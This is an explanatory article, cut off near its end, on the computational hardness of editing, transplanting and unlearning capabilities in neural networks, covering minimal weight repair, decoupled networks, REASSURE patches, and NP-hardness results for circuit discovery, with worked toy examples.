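# The computational difficulty of editing, transplanting and unlearning capabilities in neural networks

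## What are editing, transplanting and unlearning, and what does "hard" mean?

Model editing, transplantation and unlearning all change a neural network after training. Editing changes what the network does on chosen inputs, transplantation gives it a capability that another network has, and unlearning removes something it has learned. People want these operations mostly because retraining a large network from scratch is expensive. When a fact stored in a language model goes out of date, or a person invokes the right to erasure under the European Union's data protection law, the developer would like to make the needed change cheaply and leave the rest of the network alone.

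### Weights, layers and the feed-forward block

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines the simplest kind, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each layer takes a list of numbers h, multiplies it by a matrix W, adds a list of biases b and applies a simple function f to every entry, so its output is f(hW + b). Each entry of that output belongs to one neuron. The weights are the entries of W and, loosely speaking, of b. Training adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs fit the training examples.

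In the hidden layers, which are all the layers before the last, f is usually the ReLU function, relu(x) = max(0, x). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, the layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication plus a bias, so adding more of them would not let the network compute anything new.

Language models use a more complex design, the transformer, which represents each word or word fragment by its own list of numbers. A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, a small MLP that works on each position separately. Barceló and colleagues prove their results for plain MLPs, so the feed-forward block is the part of a language model most similar to the networks they study.

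### Three operations, stated as problems

A network with weights θ produces the output f(x; θ) on an input x. In an editing problem, we are given θ and an edit set, which is a list of pairs (x, y) where y is the desired output on x and differs from the current output f(x; θ). The task is to find a change δ to the weights such that f(x; θ + δ) = y for every pair in the edit set, and f(x; θ + δ) = f(x; θ) on inputs unrelated to the edit.

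Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, split this into four properties. Reliability means that the edited model gives the intended output for each edited input. Generality means that the edit carries over to similar inputs, such as paraphrases, which they formalise as a neighbourhood around each edited input. Locality means that outputs outside the neighbourhood don't change, and efficiency means that the edit uses little time and memory. They remark that researchers tend to disregard efficiency, which is a little odd, since saving time and memory is a main reason to edit.

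Locality is hard to check and to define. A network with 100 binary inputs has 2^100 possible inputs, too many to compare the old and new behaviour on all of them. In practice researchers measure the relative drop in accuracy on a test set, but an edit can score perfectly there and still have changed the network's behaviour on other inputs. Researchers also have to choose which inputs the edit should affect, because the training data don't determine this. For example, Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that should forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop asserting that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France.

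The input to transplantation is two models, A and B, and a capability that A has and B lacks, usually specified by a test that A passes. The output is a change to B's weights that lets B pass the test and keep its other abilities. The change has to come from copying, adding or merging weights; training B on examples of the task doesn't count. The simplest method takes A's weights after fine-tuning (a short extra round of training on a narrower task), subtracts its weights from before, and adds the difference, called a task vector, to B. This requires the weights of the two models to correspond entry by entry. Editing has no such requirement because it involves only one network.

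Unlearning is really two problems under one name.

Data unlearning divides the training set into a forget set and a retain set. The goal is to turn the existing model into the one that training on the retain set alone would produce, called the retraining target, or to get close to it. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights, so the same data can produce many different models. Yoon and colleagues therefore define the target as a probability distribution over models. Exact unlearning must reproduce that distribution, while approximate unlearning must come within a stated tolerance of it under a stated measure of distance. Retraining solves the problem by definition, and the open question is when a method that uses less computation can also solve it.

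Capability unlearning takes a model and a description of something it should no longer be able to do, regardless of which examples taught it. A common benchmark is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber risks, on which a lower score after unlearning counts as success. Researchers often use the term "forget set" here too, but *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (2024), a survey, notes that such a set can include many examples the model never trained on. Somebody also has to decide what the capability includes. Yoon and colleagues ask, for example, whether a model that unlearns bomb-making should lose only step-by-step instructions or also much of the relevant chemistry.

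One of their cases, extended slightly, shows that data unlearning and capability unlearning can require different results. A developer trains a model on worked maths solutions generated by another company's model, without permission, and the model gets better at maths. Later the developer has to remove the solutions. Retraining without them achieves perfect data unlearning. But if textbooks in the retain set teach much of the same maths, the new model can still solve the problems, so capability unlearning has failed. If the developer instead damages the weights until the model can't do maths at all, capability unlearning succeeds but data unlearning fails, because a model retrained without the solutions would have learned algebra from the textbooks.

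Cooper, Choquette-Choo, Bogen and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, draw a similar line between removing data from a model and suppressing content in its outputs. Their "suppression" is broader than capability unlearning because it includes filters that leave the weights unchanged. They illustrate the distinction with CommonCanvas, an image model whose only training examples of Mickey Mouse came from personal photographs, and print the picture it generates for the prompt "Mickey Mouse". Yoon and colleagues go further and would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for data unlearning, though they accept qualifiers such as "data unlearning" as a compromise if each has its own standard of success.

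### Complexity classes, with cliques as the example

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the solving time grows with input size n. An algorithm counts as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning at most about n^c steps for some fixed c. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can verify in polynomial time (Allender, Loui and Regan, 2012).

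In a graph whose vertices are people and whose edges join people who know each other, a clique is a group in which everybody knows everybody. The clique problem asks whether a graph contains a clique of a given size. Checking whether ten people form a clique takes at most 45 look-ups, one per pair, but finding a clique of ten among 100 people by brute force can mean going through about 17 trillion groups. The problem is in NP because a proposed clique can be checked in polynomial time, but nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for solving it. No such algorithm exists if P and NP differ, as is conjectured. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, many regard this conjecture as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science.

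Almost every hardness proof works by reduction, a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. For example, we can translate clique into vertex cover. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that touches every edge. If we swap the edges and non-edges of a graph with n vertices, the original graph has a clique of size k exactly when the new one has a vertex cover of size n − k. A fast algorithm for vertex cover would therefore give a fast one for clique. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Clique and vertex cover are both NP-complete.

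The class coNP contains the complements of NP questions, so a "no" answer has a short proof. One example is "Is this graph free of cliques of size k?" A single clique of that size proves the answer is "no", but nobody knows a comparably short way to prove a "yes" in general.

Σp2 is the complexity class one level above NP. Barceló and colleagues describe it as the problems NP algorithms could solve if they also got instant answers to NP questions. The clique version is to decide whether deleting h vertices can leave a graph with no clique of size k. A list of the h vertices is no longer enough to verify a yes answer easily, because checking that the remaining graph has no such clique is itself a coNP problem. When k = 2, a clique is an edge and the problem is vertex cover again, which *On Kernelization with Access to NP-Oracles* (2025) treats as a special case. Rutenburg sketched a proof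 that the general problem is Σp2-complete, and *A Note on the Complexity of Defensive Domination* (2025) gives a full proof. *The Complexity of Blocking All Solutions* (2025) explains that, under standard assumptions, problems of this kind cannot be expressed as polynomial-size mixed-integer programs, so the usual optimisation software has no compact model to work on.

Questions about neural networks belong to the same classes. The right-hand column below gives results from Barceló and colleagues for MLPs with binary inputs and a yes/no output. The exception is the first row, where answering the question only requires running the network.

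| Class | Question about a graph | Question about a network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | Is there a clique of size 3? | What is the output on this input? |
| NP-complete | Is there a clique of size k? | Can flipping at most k input bits change the output? |
| coNP-complete | Is there no clique of size k? | Do these input bits alone fix the output, whatever the others are? |
| Σp2-complete | Can deleting h vertices destroy every clique of size k? | Do some k or fewer input bits fix the output? |

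All the network questions in the table are in P for a perceptron, which is an MLP with no hidden layer, so the hardness here comes from the hidden layers. The Σp2 questions all have the form "does there exist a choice such that something holds for all cases?" Editing with strict locality also has this form (does there exist a δ such that the output stays the same for all unrelated inputs?), but we can't tell how hard it is from the form alone.

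### Ways around hardness

An NP-hard problem can still have an algorithm that is slow only when one particular quantity is large. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · n^c, where n is the input size, k is a chosen quantity, f can grow arbitrarily fast and c is a constant. Vertex cover is fixed-parameter tractable when k is the size of the cover. The best bound that *Why Is Maximum Clique Often Easy in Practice?* (Walteros and Buchanan, 2020) builds on grows roughly as 1.27^k. For k = 50 that factor is about 180,000, which is manageable even on a graph with a million vertices. Searching the same graph for a clique of 50 vertices by testing every group of 50 would take more than 10^200 checks.

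Better algorithms are unlikely to close that gap for clique. The problem is known to be W[1]-hard in k (*A Reduction-based Algorithm for the Clique Interdiction Problem*, 2025), which rules out any running time of the form f(k) · n^c unless two complexity classes that researchers believe to be different are equal. Clique does reduce to vertex cover, but the reduction turns a clique of size k into a cover of size n − k. A small k therefore gives a large cover, and the fast algorithm for vertex cover loses its advantage.

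Another way to deal with a hard problem is approximation, where the algorithm only has to come within some factor of the best answer. For vertex cover, repeatedly picking an uncovered edge and adding both its endpoints gives a cover at most twice the optimal size. Clique is much harder to approximate. In the slides for their paper, Walteros and Buchanan cite Zuckerman's 2006 result that, in a graph with n vertices, getting within a factor n^(1−ε) of the largest clique is NP-hard for any ε > 0. Returning a single vertex already achieves a factor of n, so efficient algorithms can guarantee little better in the worst case.

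"In the worst case" matters a great deal here. Worst-case hardness means that no efficient algorithm solves every instance. How hard typical instances are, the ones that people actually meet, is a separate matter, and clique is a striking illustration. Walteros and Buchanan list an artificial benchmark graph with 800 vertices that three algorithms failed to solve within four hours. Their own program solved a web graph with 18.5 million vertices in 16 seconds. (These are different programs, so the comparison is loose, but no difference in programming explains a gap like that.)

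Walteros and Buchanan's explanation depends on the gap between the size of a graph's largest clique and an upper bound on that size. The bound is d + 1, where d is the graph's degeneracy, the largest number such that some part of the graph has every vertex joined to at least d others in that part. They give an algorithm whose running time is exponential only in this gap, growing as 1.28 to the power of the gap. The gap is 0 in the web graph and 465 in the benchmark graph. A small gap guarantees an easy instance, but instances with a large gap can also be easy. A Wikipedia graph with a gap of 106 took 37 seconds to solve.

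### Three obstacles

When people call an edit or a removal "hard" or "impossible", they can mean quite different things.

One obstacle is the amount of computation required. All the necessary information is available, and if the weights have finite precision, someone with unlimited time could find the answer by trying every possible δ and checking each one on every input. NP-hardness and related notions of hardness concern only this obstacle.

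More computing time can't make up for missing information. A toy model that stores only the largest value in its training data will be 9 whether it was trained on 3, 7 and 9 or on 2, 5 and 9. If the forget set is the value 9, the retraining target is 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, and an algorithm given only the model and the forget set can't determine which is right. The definition of Yoon and colleagues gives the unlearning procedure exactly those two inputs. If the toy model had instead stored the average and the number of examples, simple arithmetic would recover the target exactly, so the size of this obstacle depends on what a given model retains.

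Some methods fail in tests. Yoon and colleagues collect cases in which supposedly forgotten content came back after a paraphrase of the question, a little further fine-tuning, or quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits). These results are evidence against the tested methods, but they don't show that every possible method would fail. They also aren't evidence of long running times, since most of these methods take much less computation than retraining.

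It isn't always obvious which obstacle a claim is about. Cooper and colleagues write that there is no way to cleanly find and delete a particular training example in a model's parameters, because people can't readily interpret the parameters. Without that reason, the claim could also be about search time or lost information. The reason suggests a limit of present methods, which better tools for reading weights might remove, though such tools would not recover the 7 or the 5 from the toy model.

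## How hard is it to find a small weight change that gives the wanted behaviour?

Since there are too many unrelated inputs to check one by one, researchers who want provable edits usually settle for a substitute. They look for the smallest change to the weights that corrects a given list of errors, and hope that a small change does little damage elsewhere. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, call this the minimal modification problem. We are given a network with weights θ, a finite set S of inputs, and for each x in S some linear constraints on the output, such as "the score of label 2 must exceed the score of label 1 by at least 0.1". The task is to

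minimise ‖δ‖ subject to A_x · f(x; θ + δ) ≤ b_x for every x in S,

where the matrix A_x and the vector b_x encode the constraints for x. The size ‖δ‖ is usually the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes to all the weights) or the L∞ norm (the largest change to any single weight).

We still have to search for δ, but checking a proposed δ is simpler than in editing with strict locality. We only have to run the changed network on the inputs in S, rather than check its behaviour on all unrelated inputs as well.

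Refaeli and Katz illustrate the search with a toy network that has one input, three hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs, one per label. On the input 1, the neurons in the last hidden layer have the values 10 and 1 and the outputs are 11 and −11, so the network chooses label 1. The goal is to make it choose label 2 by a margin of 0.1 with the smallest weight change, measured in the L1 norm. If only one layer may change, the smallest change is 2.21, which takes one output weight from 1 to −1.21 and makes the outputs −11.1 and −11. A change to two layers can be smaller, with a total of 2.11. Setting an early weight of 0.01 to zero changes the last hidden layer's 10 to 0, and raising a different output weight from −1 to 1.1 then makes the outputs 1 and 1.1.

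The change of 2.11 is not the smallest possible, and Refaeli and Katz don't claim it is. Zeroing the weight of 0.01 that feeds the neuron with the value 1 makes the outputs 10 and −10. Moving the first output weight from 1 to −1.01 then makes them −10.1 and −10, for a total change of 2.02. Their program, 3M-DNN, splits a network at a chosen layer, picks new values for the neurons there, and solves a one-layer problem on each side of the split. In the toy example, the split is one layer too early for the program to find the smaller change. 3M-DNN keeps trying new values until its time runs out and then returns the smallest change it has found, so the user never learns whether a smaller one exists.

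### Why one layer is already hard

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) traces the difficulty to the ReLU function. Its example network has one input x and three hidden neurons. When x is positive, only h2 = relu(x) and h3 = relu(x − 1) affect the output, which is h3 − h2. The output therefore falls from 0 to −1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at −1.

Suppose we double the weight on x in h3, which makes it relu(2x − 1). The neuron's output now rises twice as steeply, and the neuron switches on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1. Because changing the weight also moves the switching point, the output at a fixed input changes linearly with the weight only until some neuron switches on or off at that input. After that, it changes linearly at a different rate.

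Suppose we want to edit the network so that its output at x = 0.5 moves from −0.5 to between −1 and −0.8, and its output at x = 1.5 moves from −1 to between −0.2 and 0. We may change the weight into h2 by Δ2, the weight into h3 by Δ3 and the bias of h3 by Δ4. If we knew which neurons would be on at each point after the edit, both outputs would be linear in the changes, and the smallest edit would be the solution of a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints and can be solved in polynomial time. But the edit can switch neurons on and off. Here the only real doubt is whether h3 will be on at x = 0.5, so we only need to solve two linear programs, one for each case. The smallest edit keeps h3 off at x = 0.5, with Δ2 = 0.6, Δ3 = 1.2 and Δ4 = −0.1, for an L1 size of 1.9.

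With m neurons that might switch on or off and p samples, there are up to 2^(mp) cases. In *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021) leave the choice among these cases to a solver, giving it one yes/no variable for each neuron at each sample. Repairing the first layer of a network with six hidden neurons on 200 samples takes 1,200 such variables. Solvers can often skip most of the cases, but they aren't guaranteed to.

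Sotoudeh and Thakur state that provable repair of even a single layer is NP-hard, and they describe the formulation in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) as NP-complete. But Goldberger and colleagues only show that modification is no harder than verification, by translating modification problems into verification problems. They fix an input x and a layer to change. The earlier layers stay the same, so the chosen layer's input is fixed, and they can build a new network whose inputs are the weight changes and whose output is the edited network's output on x. They then use a verification program to check whether any weight change within the allowed size gives the desired output. Verification of this kind is NP-complete, but proving that modification is NP-hard would require a translation in the other direction.

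That direction turns out to be short, so the claim of NP-hardness is correct. Start from 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem: given a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", can we set the variables to true or false so that every clause holds? Build a network with a single input, fixed at 1, and one first-layer neuron per variable, each with weight ½. If the edit may change each of these weights by at most ½, every first-layer neuron can take any value between 0 and 1. The later layers must stay as they are, and they add up penalties:

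- For each clause there is a neuron that is positive when the clause fails. For "a or b or not c" it is relu(c − a − b), which is 1 when a and b are 0 and c is 1, and 0 for every other true/false setting.
- For each variable u there is a pair of neurons that together give u − relu(2u − 1), which is 0 when u is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

The output is the sum of the penalties. Some first-layer change of L∞ size at most ½ reduces it to 0 if and only if the formula has a solution. An efficient algorithm for finding the smallest single-layer change would therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently, even with only one input to correct. However, the later layers of this network were built by hand to encode a logic problem, and training is unlikely to produce anything like them.

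### Where the problem becomes a linear program

The output layer has no ReLU after it, so changing its weights can't switch any neuron on or off. Goldberger and colleagues observe that finding the smallest change in the L∞ norm is then a linear program. The L1 norm also gives a linear program through a standard trick, which is to add a variable t for each weight change, require the change to lie between −t and t, and minimise the sum of the t's. Goldberger and colleagues say that the absolute values in the L1 norm prevent this, but Sotoudeh and Thakur use linear programs for both norms.

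The constraints at each point must all hold at once. A requirement like "any digit except 7" is instead a choice among nine alternatives, and the number of combinations multiplies with each additional point.

To edit hidden layers, Sotoudeh and Thakur replace the network with a decoupled network, which contains two copies of the original weights. The first copy, the activation channel, runs as usual but only determines which neurons are on. The second copy, the value channel, computes the output, and each of its neurons is on exactly when the corresponding neuron in the first copy is on. The two copies start out equal, so the decoupled network initially computes the same function as the original. The edit changes only one layer of the value channel. This doesn't affect which neurons are on for a given input, so the output is linear in that layer's weights.

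In their example this gives

N'(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ2
N'(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ2 + 1.5Δ3 + Δ4.

The first output has to be at most −0.8, so Δ2 must be at least 0.6. With Δ2 = 0.6, the second output reaches −0.2 only if 1.5Δ3 + Δ4 is at least 1.7. The smallest L1 change that satisfies this is Δ3 = 1.133 and Δ4 = 0. The total L1 size, including Δ2, is 1.733, which is less than the 1.9 needed for the ordinary network.

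If we copy these weights back into the ordinary network, h3 switches on at about x = 0.47 and the output at 0.5 is −0.733, outside the required range. In the decoupled network h3 still switches on at x = 1, but the output jumps there from −1.6 to about −0.47. The original function had no jump. So the linear program solves a different problem, in which the edited model has twice as many weights and doesn't have to be continuous.

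For a finite list of points, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and either returns the smallest change to the chosen layer of the decoupled network or proves that no change to that layer works. It also handles smooth activation functions by replacing them with their tangent lines in the value channel. For ReLU networks, it can correct infinitely many inputs at once, such as every point on the line between two images. The network is linear on each piece of that line, so correcting a piece's endpoints corrects everything between them. But the number of pieces can be exponential in the worst case, and Sotoudeh and Thakur apply the method only to lines and two-dimensional slices.

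### Does a small weight change do little harm?

In their largest test, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, on 752 photographs that such classifiers often get wrong. The network classified 18.6% of these photographs correctly before the repair. They measured the harm from the repair as the drop from 93.6% accuracy on about 500 ordinary images.

| Method | Accuracy on the 752 photographs | Accuracy lost on ordinary images | Time |
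| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear program, best layer | 100% | 5.3 points | 8 min |
| Fine-tuning, batches of 16 | 100% | 13.4 points | 2 h 33 min |
| Fine-tuning, batches of 2 | 100% | 15.4 points | 1 h 22 min |
| Fine-tuning one layer, stopped early | 19.4% | none | 3 min |

The 5.3-point figure is slightly optimistic because it comes from the best of the ten layers they tried, which they chose by the harm on the same ordinary images. For two of the ten, the algorithm proved that no repair exists, and for another it ran out of time.

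Their results on handwritten digits favour the linear program less clearly than their paper suggests. They tried to make a small network classify digits correctly under any amount of fog along 100 lines, each running from a clean image to a foggy one. The linear program lowered accuracy on clean digits by 2.4 points, raised it on new foggy digits by 42.9 points and took 11 minutes. Fine-tuning with a well-chosen learning rate lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points, raised foggy accuracy by 60 points and took 1.6 seconds. With a higher learning rate, it lowered clean accuracy by 31.4 points. The linear program's advantages in this test are that it guarantees the right answer at every point on the lines and needs no tuning.

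On a network that advises pilots how to avoid collisions, the linear program took 21 seconds to correct ten two-dimensional slices of the input space. It broke none of the 5,466 inputs that the network had handled correctly, while fine-tuning broke 650. Sotoudeh and Thakur contrast this with the method of Goldberger and colleagues, which repaired only three points of the same network in several days. The comparison is loose, because Goldberger and colleagues report that their program had already found the third modification and was verifying a safety property on all inputs when they stopped it.

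Goldberger and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a minimal weight change can greatly change behaviour. They trained a digit classifier with 100 watermarks, which are secret inputs with odd labels that let a vendor recognise its own network, and then computed the smallest output-layer change that removes some of them. When they minimised the L∞ norm, removing one watermark cut accuracy from 97% to 87% on average, removing five cut it to 59%, and removing all 100 cut it to 5%, which is worse than guessing among ten digits. The L∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any weight, so once one weight has moved by 0.34, moving the others by as much does not increase the norm, and the solution for a single watermark moved almost all of the 1,500 output weights. Minimising the L1 norm instead kept accuracy at 94% on average after one removal, but the worst case was 56%.

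Majd and colleagues likewise argue, in general terms, that staying close to the original weights is not enough to preserve performance. Their program therefore also minimises error on samples of the original training data, so it needs access to some of that data.

Finding a smaller change may not help much either. Refaeli and Katz ran 2,000 single-error repairs on a digit classifier with six hidden layers. Allowing two layers to change instead of one reduced the average L∞ size of the change from 0.0307 to 0.0305 and raised average accuracy from 93.94% to 93.97%. In a single trial with three layers, their tool, 3M-DNN, returned a change of size 0.251, larger than any of the 2,000 one-layer changes. Allowing more layers to change can't increase the true minimum, so the search probably missed smaller changes.

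### Adding neurons instead of changing weights

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) limits the change in the network's function instead of the change in its weights. Its method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights alone and adds the output of a small patch network to the original network's output. A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions. Within each region, the same neurons are on and the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. REASSURE finds the region that contains the faulty input and uses a linear program to find the smallest correction that works throughout that region. It confines the correction to the region with a "support network", whose value is 1 inside the region and falls to 0 just outside it. Where the value is 0, a large negative offset inside the patch's ReLUs switches the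 patch off.

In their example, the output should stay between 0 and 2 but is 2.6 at the point (0.9, 0.9). In the region around that point, the output is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. Adding the correction −½x₁ − ½x₂ lowers the output at the point to 1.7.

Fu and Li prove that, for piecewise-linear networks, REASSURE always finds a repair in time polynomial in the size of the network and the number of faulty linear regions. This doesn't contradict the NP-hardness of single-layer repair, because REASSURE may add neurons. The number of faulty regions is at most the number of points when repairing a list of faulty points, but it can be exponential when repairing an area. Correct regions are guaranteed to stay correct only if the support network's output falls off steeply enough. Fu and Li prove that some steepness suffices but leave bounding it to future work.

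REASSURE causes very little measured harm. It removed all 100 watermarks from the network of Goldberger and colleagues with accuracy unchanged at 96.8%. On another digit classifier, it corrected 100 errors and raised test accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0%, compared with 96.1% after repair in a decoupled network. The 100 errors came from the 10,000-image test set, so correcting them accounts for the whole gain, and the patches had no net effect on the other test images. This is excellent locality, but it suggests that the patches hardly generalise, because the linear region around one image rarely contains another.

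For a large image classifier with about 60 million weights, Fu and Li attach the patch to a hidden layer near the end of the network, where there are fewer dimensions. This adds about 500,000 weights, and locality then holds for the values in that layer instead of for the images. After 50 corrections, the patched network's accuracy had fallen from 83.1% to 81.3%, and the decoupled network's had fallen to 68.9%.

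### What carries over from the hardness of training

Training means finding weights that fit a list of examples. It is the special case of modification in which the starting weights are all zero, every layer may change, and the change may be any size. An algorithm that solved every modification problem would therefore also solve every training problem.

Blum and Rivest proved in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* (1988) that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete even for a network with two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum passes a threshold. With a single such neuron the question is a linear program, so the difficulty comes from deciding which examples should turn each hidden neuron on or off.

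Later results imply that training all of a network's layers is probably outside NP. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) proved that training is complete for the existential theory of the reals, the class of problems that amount to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Bertschinger and colleagues (2022) extended the proof to fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs. Polynomials appear because weights in successive layers multiply each other. If only one layer may change, no such products arise, and the problem is in NP because a linear program can find the weights given a guess of which neurons are on at which data points.

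Much of this has little bearing on a short list of edits to a trained network. Changing the output biases is enough to correct one input. We can correct p inputs by changing the output weights if the last hidden layer's activations on those inputs are linearly independent, which is typical when the layer has more than p neurons. Solving linear equations then gives weights that produce any outputs we like on those inputs. In such cases, it is easy to find some δ, and only the smallest δ is hard to find. The size of δ is only loosely related to the harm it does, so finding the smallest one may not be the problem an editor most needs to solve.

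The problem becomes hard again with longer lists, because an exact solution may not exist and we then have to look for the best compromise. Finding an exact fit for a single ReLU neuron is still a linear program, because a positive target means the neuron must be on and a target of zero means it must be off. If no exact fit exists, the targets no longer determine when the neuron should be on. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that even approximating the lowest achievable error of one ReLU neuron is NP-hard, by a reduction from the problem of satisfying a logic circuit with as few inputs as possible set to true.

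## How hard is it to find the part of a network that carries a capability?

Most of the repair methods above leave the user to choose which layer to change. This would be easier if the user knew in advance which part of the network produces the behaviour. They could then edit only the weights in that part, which should help locality. To delete a capability, they could remove only the neurons it depends on, and to transplant one, they could copy those neurons instead of all the network's weights.

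A search for the part of a network that carries a capability can succeed only if such a part exists. Many researchers who study the insides of trained networks start from the "circuit hypothesis", that a network may implement its capabilities in small subnetworks, called circuits. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) work out how long it takes to find circuits in an MLP. The time depends on what we want the circuit to do, and they define a separate problem for each purpose.

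### Five questions about a circuit

Suppose a network gives some output on an input x. Deleting a neuron means setting its value to zero.

- **Sufficiency:** is there a set of at most u neurons that still gives this output when we delete all the others? This is the set we would want to copy.
- **Ablation:** is there a set of at most u neurons whose deletion changes the output?
- **Clamping:** is there a set of at most u neurons such that fixing all their values at a given number r changes the output?
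- **Patching:** run the network on another input y and record every neuron's value. Is there a set of at most k neurons such that overwriting their values on x with the recorded ones produces the output for y? The same set has to work for every x in a given list.
- **Robustness:** given a set H of neurons, does the output survive the deletion of any k or fewer of them?

These are the local versions, which concern one input or a short list of inputs. The global versions require the same thing on every possible input. A capability usually appears on a great many inputs, so the local versions are a modest requirement.

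| Question | Local version | Global version | Shallow network, small set of neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficiency | NP-complete | Σp2-complete | W[1]-hard |
| Ablation | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σp2 | W[1]-hard |
| Clamping | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σp2 | W[1]-hard |
| Patching | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σp2 | W[2]-hard |
| Robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Πp2 | coW[1]-hard |

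Πp2 and coW[1] contain the complements of the problems in Σp2 and W[1]. W[2] contains W[1], so a W[2]-hard problem is at least as unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable as a W[1]-hard one. The last column therefore means the problems stay hard even when the network has few layers and the set of neurons is small. Clamping is already hard in a network with a single hidden layer.

Robustness has a way out. If H contains only a few neurons, we can delete every possible combination of them and run the network each time. For 20 neurons that means about a million runs, whatever the size of the rest of the network. For 50 neurons it is about 10^15, so this helps only with a short list of suspects. (For the global version, the table of results in the paper also requires the number of input neurons to be small, although the text claims tractability without that condition.)

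Ablating one circuit may not remove a capability if the network has another that does the same job. Removing it can therefore require a set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit, which Adolfi and colleagues call a necessary circuit. Finding a small necessary circuit is NP-hard even for a single input, and they place the problem only in Σp2, because checking a proposed set seems to require going through all the sufficient circuits.

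Finding a circuit that is only close to the smallest, which would often be enough, can also be hard. Under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient algorithms for sufficiency, ablation, clamping and patching that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit. Under the same assumptions, they rule out efficient schemes that can get within any percentage of the smallest size we choose, however small, and three kinds of probabilistic algorithm. The sufficiency results leave open looser guarantees, such as a circuit at most twice as large as the smallest. The proofs for ablation and patching rule out such a guarantee for every constant factor.

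Some questions that sound similar are easy. To find all the neurons whose value is high on every cat picture in a test set and low on every other picture, we only have to run the network on each picture and check the values. Testing whether each of these neurons individually affects the output is quick too. Choosing a combination of neurons is hard because the effect of deleting one can depend on which others are still there.

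### A triangle in a network of ten neurons

*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that the sufficient-circuit problem is NP-hard by reducing the clique problem to it. The reduction turns a graph with |V| vertices and |E| edges into a network of |V| + |E| + 2 neurons. This network has a sufficient circuit of k(k−1)/2 + k + 2 neurons exactly when the graph has a clique of size k.

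Take four people, A, B, C and D. The first three all know each other, and D knows only C. This graph has four vertices and four edges, and we are looking for a clique of three, which is a triangle. The network has ten neurons in four layers:

- One input neuron has the value 1.
- Four vertex neurons, one per person, copy the value of the input neuron.
- Four edge neurons, one per acquaintance, check that both people are present. The neuron for the edge between A and B is relu(A + B − 1), which is 1 if both vertex neurons are 1 and 0 if either is missing.
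- One output neuron adds up the edge neurons, subtracts 2 and answers "yes" if the result is above zero.

With all ten neurons in place, the result is 4 − 2 = 2, so the network outputs "yes". A sufficient circuit must also output "yes", so it needs at least three edge neurons and the vertex neurons at both ends of each edge. The edges AB, BC and AC have only three endpoints between them, so they give a circuit of 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 neurons. Any three edges that don't form a triangle have at least four endpoints and need at least nine neurons.

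If the four people instead know each other in a ring, A to B to C to D and back to A, the graph still has four vertices and four edges, but it has no triangle. The network again has ten neurons, and its smallest sufficient circuit has nine.

The construction works for cliques of any size, not just triangles, which are easy to find. An efficient algorithm for finding the smallest sufficient circuit would therefore also solve the clique problem efficiently.

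The construction also shows why the problem is no easier for shallow networks. However large the graph is, the network has four layers, one input neuron, one output neuron and no weight above 1, and the size of the circuit depends only on k. An algorithm that was fast for shallow networks and small circuits would also find small cliques in large graphs quickly, which is unlikely because clique is W[1]-hard. Limiting both the number of layers and their width makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable, but only because it limits the total number of neurons enough for an algorithm to try every subset.

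Suppose an algorithm always found a circuit at most d neurons larger than the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues join d + 1 copies of the hard part of the network into one larger network. The circuit the algorithm finds there has at most d surplus neurons, so at least one copy has none. The algorithm has therefore solved that copy exactly, and we can read off the clique from it.

Global sufficiency is harder because even checking a proposed circuit is a coNP problem. The proof of Σp2-completeness starts from a list of conditions, such as "a and b and not c", at least one of which holds in every case. The problem is to decide whether some k of them are enough to cover every case. The proof turns each condition into a pair of neurons in a network that outputs "yes" on every input, so a small circuit that also always outputs "yes" corresponds to a short list of conditions that covers every case.

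### Settling for a quasi-minimal circuit

If we delete the edge neuron AB from the first network, which has ten neurons, three edge neurons remain and the answer is still "yes". Deleting any of the nine remaining neurons would change the answer to "no", so this circuit is minimal. It isn't the smallest circuit, though, which has eight neurons.

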